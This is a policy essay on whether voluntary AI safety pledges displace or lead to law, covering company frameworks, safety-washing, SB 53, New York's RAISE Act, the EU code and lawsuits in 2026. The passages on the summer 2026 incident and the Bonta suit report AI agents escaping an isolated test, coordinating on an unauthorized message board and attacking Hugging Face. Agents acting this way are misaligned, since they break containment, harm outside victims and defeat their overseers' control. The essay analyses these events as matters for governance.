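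Companies may also defend rules they know. A signer that pays for outside audits would benefit from a law that made its competitors buy them too, but might resist one that also placed government evaluators in its offices. Such a company could cite the accord's sentence about future law, which mentions codifying "these steps" but not going beyond them.

Other businesses can push the standard up. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would profit from stricter rules on who may do that work. That interest is a reason for caution about her argument, but it also shows that a pledge can create a lobby for a stricter version of itself.

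The risk is more serious when a law treats the industry's standard as sufficient. In 1971, the new US workplace safety agency, OSHA, adopted exposure limits for about 400 chemicals, most of them from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. The association kept revising its list, but most of OSHA's limits haven't changed. In 1989, OSHA tried to tighten or add limits for 376 substances with a single rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA hadn't shown a significant risk for each substance.

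In that case, the voluntary standard stayed flexible, but the version copied into law became rigid. Critics of AI pledges are right that an industry's standard can become a lasting ceiling, but here that happened because the standard was written into law, which is what defenders hope pledges will lead to. A statute can avoid this problem by letting a regulator update the details, provided the regulator doesn't have to justify every change from scratch.

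### Federal preemption

Congress could also lock in a low standard by overriding stricter state laws (federal preemption). A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If the federal standard is weak, a floor still lets California try a stronger law and other states copy it if it works, whereas a ceiling prevents both.

A pledge isn't law, so it can't preempt anything. The danger is that Congress might write the accord's four steps into a statute, decide that they are enough, and forbid states to require more. The minimum that companies had agreed to voluntarily would then become the most that any American government could require of them.

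Congress has tried to preempt state AI laws several times. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill later that year. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws.

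As of early December 2026, Congress had not done so. Duball says state legislatures are still filling the gap, mostly with laws on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions, though California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models. None of the three major proposals that Transformer compared in December would override stronger state laws. Senator Cruz still wants federal standards to deal with the differences between states, so his bill, if he introduces it, may be the one that sets a ceiling on state laws.

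Preemption could also make a federal law stricter. Companies dislike following many different state laws, and might accept demanding federal rules in return for a single standard. Underdal's law doesn't cover this kind of exchange, because the companies would no longer be judging the safety rules on their own merits. The public would get a higher standard at first, but states could no longer raise it later. Whether that is a good trade depends on how fast AI changes and how often Congress is willing to revise the law, and its record since 2023 isn't encouraging.

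### Promises that companies rewrite

Voluntary AI pledges seem unlikely to ossify, because companies can change their safety policies whenever they like and often do. The usual account of ossification assumes that a standard stays fixed once companies adopt it.

The three developers that had frameworks before Seoul have since revised them in both directions. These are some of the main changes.

| Date | Company | Stricter or broader | Looser |
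|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels for dangerous capabilities; an approach to models that deceive their operators | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | New research categories, including models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards | Persuasion no longer a tracked danger; safeguards may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
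| May 2025 | Anthropic | | Security standard no longer covers theft by some employees who already have access to systems that handle model weights |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation added; safety reviews extended to some large internal uses | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases | No more unconditional promise to stop training if adequate safeguards aren't ready |

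Anthropic's May 2025 change came eight days before the company first applied the security standard, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company protected that model more strongly than earlier ones, but the timing suggests that a requirement is most vulnerable when a company is about to have to meet it.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to hold back if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. The February 2026 revision separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made a possible delay depend partly on whether it was leading the race. Anthropic reasoned that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors kept going.

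OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on similar reasoning, although the company promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that one developer's security measures lose much of their value if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. These policies give the least willing company influence over the others without any negotiated agreement, even if that company never signed a pledge.

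Across these revisions, companies have mostly added dangers to study, reports to publish and reviews to hold, while loosening the conditions under which they would have to stop or spend heavily on security. The joint pledges changed in the same way between 2024 and 2026, adding auditors and board committees and dropping the promise not to build a dangerous model. The added procedures help outsiders notice a problem, but they burden a company far less than a halt would.

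Companies sometimes do more than they have promised. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026, the day before the accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model, as Rugaber and colleagues report. A written policy can therefore understate what a company does as well as overstate it. But OpenAI can reverse the decision as easily as it made it, and competitors have no assurance that it would make the same choice again.

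This looks more like erosion than ossification. A standard ossifies when it is too difficult to change as more capable models make it less adequate, and it erodes when it is easy to weaken, especially once it becomes burdensome. Both can happen at once. The text of the Seoul commitments has stayed the same since 2024, but the frameworks that give it meaning have changed. A legislator who checks only whether a company is still a signatory would miss those changes.

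A pledge that erodes may also do more harm than one that ossifies if it has displaced a law. Legislators could drop a bill because companies made a strong promise, then see the promise weakened a year later. They could revive the bill, but the Swiss experiment on greenwashing suggests that voters who learn of a disappointing pledge don't necessarily demand a law instead.

Ossification and erosion call for nearly opposite remedies. An expiry date or scheduled review would force someone to reopen an ossified standard, while preventing erosion requires an authority that can stop companies from reopening a standard whenever it becomes expensive. A statute that copied today's safety frameworks in full would prevent further erosion, but it could also remain in force decades after the industry's own experts considered it outdated, as OSHA's chemical limits have.

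## Pledges as cover for unsafe conduct

The fourth premise of the ossification argument is that a company under suspicion can point to the pledge it signed. Even if the company has quietly loosened that pledge, it can still impress people who remember only the original. Critics call this use of pledges safety-washing, but they also apply the word to broken promises, weak promises and doubtful research, not all of which help to prevent legislation.

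### What counts as safety-washing

A company safety-washes when it uses safety promises to appear more careful than it is. Suppose a developer promises outside testers a month to examine each new model. If it gives them a week and keeps advertising a month, it is safety-washing. If it plans to give them the month but has to cut off access because of a security breach, and says so, it made an honest promise that it couldn't keep. This becomes safety-washing only if the company keeps citing the promise as proof of its caution.

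Now suppose the developer promised testers only an "appropriate" amount of time and gave them a week. It kept its vague promise, even if many people expected more. This becomes safety-washing if the developer encourages their mistake, for example by calling the week of testing a thorough examination.

A company can safety-wash without lying. *Beware safety washing*, a forum post from January 2023, gives the example of a company that publicizes its safety team but gives it little power. A reader objected that nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, so the term could become a "bludgeon" against anyone with different priorities. A specific pledge reduces that problem, because critics can judge the company by what it promised rather than by their own theory of safety.

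Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly in *Safetywashing*, applying it to capability improvements that companies misrepresent as safety advances. They measured how closely dozens of models' scores on safety tests tracked the models' general ability. For one common test of whether a chatbot gives answers people prefer, the correlation was 79 percent, so a developer could raise its score just by training a more capable model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats such misrepresentation as one form of safety-washing among others. The two meanings can overlap. For example, the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments promised to advance AI safety research, and a company could claim credit for work that mostly made its models more capable.

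### Ethics as an escape from regulation

The accusation is older than the current pledges. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that much of the debate about technology ethics offered an "easy alternative" to government regulation. He credited the term "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference that May. One of his examples was a panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for this.

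Wagner also criticized the European Commission for planning AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it didn't just call for those rights to be implemented. As ethical principles, they would become binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough to make the Commission act. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the guidelines did not prevent a law, though they may have delayed it.

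A July 2022 post called *Safetywashing* proposed that term by analogy with greenwashing, although one commenter remembered hearing it in AI ethics circles in 2018. The post describes a small butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron maintains cheaply and advertises at great expense. It also concedes that greenwashing often does some good. An AI pledge could likewise improve a company's conduct a little while making that conduct look much better than it is.

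Wagner's charge combines hiding bad conduct with escaping the law, but a company can do one without the other. A pledge might win over customers without affecting any bill. To work as cover against regulation, it has to meet three conditions:

- The company's conduct falls short of the impression the pledge gives.
- Outsiders can't tell.
- The people who would otherwise demand or write a law relax.

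The survey experiments tested the last condition, with mixed results.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The best evidence on conduct and visibility comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored the fifteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023, plus Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. One question is whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it for their jobs.

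Two of the researchers answered all 30 questions for each company and agreed on 76 percent of the answers. The whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked about.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done without the pledge.

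| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 53% |
| Security testing | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two averages for model weights, 17 percent in its summary and 23 percent in its detailed results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the introduction among eleven companies with zero. Either average is the lowest of the eight.

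Wang and colleagues also found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public whether companies were keeping them. This is good evidence that outsiders often couldn't tell whether companies were keeping their commitments, but it is harder to say whether the companies' conduct fell short.

### What a company's silence means

A zero in the study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company can have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some signers also develop few models of their own and so have few weights to protect. Five companies had some public evidence of protecting their weights, and if only half of those that do so say how, the true number would be about ten.

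Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking, many of them because they don't make models that produce audio or images. The eight companies that do averaged 84 percent. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The researchers gave credit in such cases because the commitments set no clear standard.

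Public reporting is the fairest test because the companies promised to do it, so a company that stays silent may be breaking its promise. Even OpenAI lost two of the seven points, for not adequately reporting its main model's limitations or suitable uses. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. Some of the others may not have owed any, because the commitments covered only new models above a certain level of ability. Where companies did fall short, the pledge does little to hide it, since anyone who reads the documents can see what is missing.

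Some of the companies' claims about their own compliance come closer to safety-washing. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for its program to reward outsiders who report flaws, but didn't specify that the program covered AI systems. Both companies may have interpreted vague commitments in their own favor without intending to deceive anyone.

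The 2023 signers promised "robust" ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. For *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested Meta's audio watermark on five clips. The detector recognized all five originals but only one of ten copies with a changed speed or added noise. Meta's image and video watermarks did much better: the detectors recognized all ten originals and 19 of 20 altered copies. These samples are small, but they show how much the word "robust" leaves open. The promise didn't say what changes a watermark had to survive, so a company can say it kept its promise even if its watermark is lost when someone speeds up a recording.

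### The companies and SB 1047

If companies intend to keep their promises, a law requiring the same conduct should cost them relatively little. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, tested this. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, describes it as covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm and put safeguards in place. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener said the bill called for safety evaluations that companies had already committed to perform.

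OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. It supported the goal of safe development but wanted Congress and federal agencies to regulate frontier models, and warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It cited the White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way and said they "reinforced our existing practices". The letter comes close to showing a pledge displacing a law, because OpenAI used an existing pledge to argue against the bill, though it didn't offer a new one in exchange for dropping it.

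OpenAI also listed three federal bills it had endorsed. It said they would support the government's AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and train the workforce, but it described nothing in them that would have required OpenAI to test a model.

Other signers also resisted the bill. ThePrint reports that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters expressing concerns, and that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development. Eight members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, according to Fortune (2024). DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticized the company's position.

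Anthropic had signed the same White House commitments but cautiously favored the bill. It had offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and they accepted many of its changes, including dropping a proposed new regulator and narrowing the state's power to act before harm occurred. In a letter to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI's, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, said that California should probably pass the bill.

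In giving its reasons, Anthropic in effect described how a pledge can provide cover. It wrote that some companies had no safety policy or only a vague one, and that the public and lawmakers could not verify that companies followed their plans. Nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its tests. SB 1047 would have required companies to adopt a policy and be honest about it. Anthropic added that disclosure alone would leave companies free to adopt very weak policies, with only public disapproval to discourage them. It also doubted that Congress would act in time.

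Companies that had signed the same pledge took opposite sides on a law, so a signature is weak evidence of a company's motive. Opposing the law doesn't prove bad faith either. A company might intend to test its models and still not want a state attorney general second-guessing how it tests them. Anthropic raised a version of that concern while supporting the bill.

OpenAI may have hoped that the White House commitments would reassure California's legislators, but the state senate passed the bill by 29 votes to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by his office. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He did not base the veto on the companies' promises. Wiener responded that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

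### Election money and federal bills

Companies and their leaders have since spent far more on politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic and Greg Brockman. The center published its estimate on September 29, the day Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI.

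That total includes money from opposing sides. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes groups that aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. The largest such network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors in OpenAI, rather than from OpenAI itself. Its main rival, Public First, favors AI safeguards, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to that side in February 2026.

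The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to figures from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that are summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI groups backed in the general election also lost. Candidates lose for many reasons, but these results aren't what one would expect if the industry's promises had put voters at ease.

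The spending against Bores is stronger evidence about motive than a letter opposing one bill, because defeating a legislator discourages others from proposing any law. But it is evidence only about the donors, some of whom say they want a single federal standard instead of many state laws. A donor can hold that view and still sincerely support a safety pledge.

A better test is whether a company supports a binding rule once lawmakers have met its stated objection. OpenAI's main objection in 2024 was that the rules should be federal. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This makes the earlier objection look more sincere. But OpenAI was under pressure over its security incidents at the time, and it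 may have backed the bill because it expected some law to pass and could accept this one.

Rubio-Licht also quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that outside evaluators alone can't change companies' behavior. She wants companies to be required to fix the problems evaluators find. Without that requirement, a company could support a law on evaluations and still have little to fear from a bad result.

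Anthropic also asked for a binding law on terms that suited it. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not have needed a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

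The draft's high bar for blocking a model fits the dislike of enforcement before harm that Anthropic expressed in 2024. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which is harder to reconcile with the company's earlier argument that California should act because Congress might not. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. With the draft, Anthropic was both seeking legislation and trying to limit it, so classifying companies as simply supporters or opponents of regulation would miss part of its position.

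### Whether a promise makes a company easier to criticize

Defenders of pledges reply that a public promise exposes a company as much as it protects it. The Wang study partly supports this, since it could score sixteen companies because the White House had published their promises. It also cites research on an older index of technology companies' human rights policies, which found that such scores gave social movements useful and newsworthy information. It is unknown whether a low score on the White House commitments harmed any company.

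The security incidents of summer 2026 were a harder test. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI's pledges did little to make the attack on Hugging Face easier to criticize. Hugging Face was an outside victim, so people would have had reason to object even if OpenAI had never promised anything. Critics could also quote little from the 2023 commitments, in which companies agreed to test models for hacking abilities but did not clearly promise that the models would stay contained during a test. The White House accord covered models that hack into other systems, but the companies signed it more than two months after the attack.

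The incident did lead lawmakers to ask for a different kind of promise. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Wiener's office, reports that Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech of Illinois urged companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. All three had written binding state laws on frontier AI, so they evidently didn't see a pledge as a replacement for one. Senator Wiener's office explains that they wanted companies to act while governments were still catching up. They also wanted independent verification, which the 2023 commitments lacked. With it, critics could catch a company breaking the agreement before anyone else was harmed.

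## Laws built on company promises

Two of the lawmakers who asked companies for that pact had already written company promises into law. Scott Wiener's SB 53 requires large AI developers in California to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and Alex Bores's RAISE Act does much the same in New York. Defenders of pledges can cite these laws and a European code of practice as the outcome they predicted. The texts clearly resemble the earlier pledges, but it is harder to tell how much the pledges contributed to the laws.

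### How a promise becomes a rule

Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a cycle that starts with one company's internal policy, such as the one Anthropic adopted in 2023. Governments then gather companies behind broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Companies work out how to meet those goals, and the methods that work become best practice. If too few companies follow the practice, or it proves inadequate, legislators make it law and may add requirements that companies had not volunteered for.

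Pledges help partly by showing what is feasible. Legislators who regulate a new technology in advance can easily choose rules that backfire. Wildeford's example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews sometimes take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects. Requiring a practice that several companies already follow is safer, and drafters can borrow the companies' wording.

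A pledge also changes how much a law would cost each company. Suppose one developer already spends $40 million a year on safety tests and its rival spends nothing. A law requiring those tests, plus $2 million a year of paperwork, would add $2 million to the first company's annual costs and $42 million to its rival's. The first company would gain from the law if its rival's savings had been costing it more than $2 million a year in lost business. This is why firms in Lyon and Salant's model switch to lobbying for a law.

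The same arithmetic limits how strict a law the first company will support. If the required tests cost $100 million, it would have to spend another $62 million and might join its rival in opposing the bill. Companies that keep their pledges are therefore most useful as allies when a law requires roughly what they already do.

Wildeford compares AI to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before regulators made them binding. But Congress began regulating aviation in 1926, at the industry's request and only twelve years after the first scheduled passenger airline began flying. This history is better evidence that firms sometimes want regulation than that regulators should wait decades while firms follow voluntary practices.

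He also doubts that AI leaves enough time for the whole cycle. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

### The argument over scaling policies

AI researchers had a version of this argument in the fall of 2023, after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company promises to train or release more capable models only once the safeguards it specifies are in place. At the Bletchley summit that November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these policies were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

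Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on the idea, argued that companies adopting such policies made effective regulation more likely. He said he would have had serious reservations if he had thought they made it less likely. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic saw the policies as a practical route to a pause, because they named the conditions under which a company would stop and those under which it could resume.

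Critics thought the policies would reassure governments without limiting companies much. Siméon Campos of the French group SaferAI wrote that they left out basic risk management steps, such as stating how much risk is acceptable. The campaign group ControlAI objected that the policies let companies keep building more powerful models when governments should be stopping them.

Much of this disagreement was about the future, and the next two years gave each side some evidence. If the policies were prototypes, companies that had them should have supported laws based on them. Anthropic supported SB 1047 cautiously in 2024 and SB 53 more firmly in September 2025. It said SB 53 would formalize what it and other developers already did, and that without such a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure, which is the concern behind the cost example above. In 2024, OpenAI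 behaved more as the critics expected, citing the White House commitments in its letter opposing SB 1047.

The critics were also right about the promise to stop, which both sides considered central. It was the most demanding part of a scaling policy, and no American state has made it compulsory. California's law covers the parts of the prototype that involve writing, publishing and reporting. A company must follow any conditions for stopping that it sets for itself, but it doesn't have to set any. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop in February 2026, five months after the governor signed SB 53.

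### What California made binding

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legislature found that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. This almost exactly matches the last step of Wildeford's cycle, because legislators found a useful practice that too few companies followed well.

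The table compares the main clauses with earlier pledges.

| What SB 53 requires of large developers | Closest earlier promise | What legislators added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | A duty to follow it and review it every year |
| Describe danger thresholds and safeguards | Seoul, 2024 | A legal definition of catastrophic risk, but no required threshold |
| Describe how the company uses outside evaluators | White House, 2023, and Seoul | A statement for each new model of how far outsiders were involved |
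| Describe how it protects unreleased model weights | White House, 2023 | A duty to do what the description says |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | White House, 2023 | A deadline, no later than release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No close equivalent | A three-month schedule, or another reasonable one |
| Report critical safety incidents | General promises to share information | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
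| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | No close equivalent | An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | No close equivalent | An anonymous internal channel and a right to sue |

Nearly everything in the top half of the table comes from pledges. Legislators added most of the ways to catch a company that breaks a pledge, and employees may be the most important of these. When researchers scored the White House commitments, outsiders could not tell how companies protected their model weights, but an engineer at the company might know.

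The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including each time a company fails to follow its own framework. That maximum is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The fine alone probably won't change a decision about a major product, though a public lawsuit might.

SB 53 can also give legal force to documents that are not binding. The state's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least as strict as California's. A company can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but it violates SB 53 if it makes that choice and doesn't meet the document's standards. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked California to go much further and treat companies as compliant if they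 signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original text barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act drops the ban on release and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

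The amended act is still stricter than California's in some ways. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. An office with its own staff can question developers before anything goes wrong, which a prosecutor rarely does. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York has not yet applied it to a company.

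In the European Union, binding duties came before the code of practice. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report incidents, evaluate and secure the models, and reduce serious risks. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and others. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, set levels of unacceptable risk and stay below them, much as signers of the Seoul commitments did.

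The drafters also made several of those promises more demanding. Companies at Seoul agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", while the code generally requires signers to use independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Every signer also has to assess four dangers named in the code, including loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons.

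| | California | New York, as amended | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Code signers write one and give it to regulators; others must show compliance another way |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
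| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Only the European penalty rises with the company's revenue. A developer with revenue of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to impose such fines on these developers in August 2026.

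Meta signed the White House and Seoul pledges but refused to sign the European code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. Meta's decision suggests that companies read a text more critically when a regulator will use it to judge them.

### When a court can use a promise

A company's promise can become legally enforceable without a new statute. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to mislead customers about things that matter to those customers. If a developer advertises that it tests every model in a sealed environment but knows the environment leaks, a prosecutor can sue over the advertisement. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* advises companies to treat such public statements as claims a regulator could check against their internal records.

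Deception law works best against specific statements about the present. A court may dismiss "we take safety seriously" as a boast that nobody relies on. A company that sincerely promises to do something next year and then changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone either. The law also can't hold a company to promises it never made, so on its own it gives companies a reason not to make any. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

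Negligence law can apply to a company that made no promise. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. Courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do. Drawing on *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, Wildeford argues that once a safety practice from a pledge becomes common, an injured person can cite it against a developer that skipped it. A developer that didn't sign the pledge then faces some legal pressure to adopt the practice.

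But a company can follow its industry's practice and still be held liable. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs at the time had none. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise decide that the safety tests all the AI companies agreed to were inadequate.

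Negligence law usually applies only after someone has been hurt, and victims can recover only what the company can pay. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The threat of damages does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt a company many times over, because the company would pay no more for it than for a much smaller disaster that also bankrupted it.

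Regulators can also secure a company's promises in a binding agreement. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed an agreement that required security commitments from the company. These included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. Bonta could ask for more than a public pledge because OpenAI needed his approval.

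### The lawsuits of 2026

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances (activities that endanger or interfere with the public), but not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists claims from the complaint and doesn't mention SB 53 among them either. The listed claims include that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and developed highly capable models without safeguards to match.

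OpenAI's assurances are central to the case. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also says it broke its internal policies and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

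OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that Bonta seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive.

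Bonta may have had practical reasons to lead with the older laws. SB 53 provides for fines, but he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But a statement that misled thousands of customers could produce a large total.

The attack also does not clearly fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute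 whether agents that broke out of a hacking test meet that description. Pledges gave legislators little help because none had defined a reportable incident.

A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones. If the policies OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53.

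Florida also used a company's words when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. PPC Land reports that the state quotes OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" and the company's advertisements to parents about protections for teenagers. California's law on catastrophic risk has no bearing on those claims.

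A private suit filed the same month, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), includes a claim of negligent undertaking. Under that doctrine, someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care, even if they had no duty to take it on. The doctrine could suit safety pledges well, because a company that volunteers to screen its models for a danger might then be liable for screening them carelessly.

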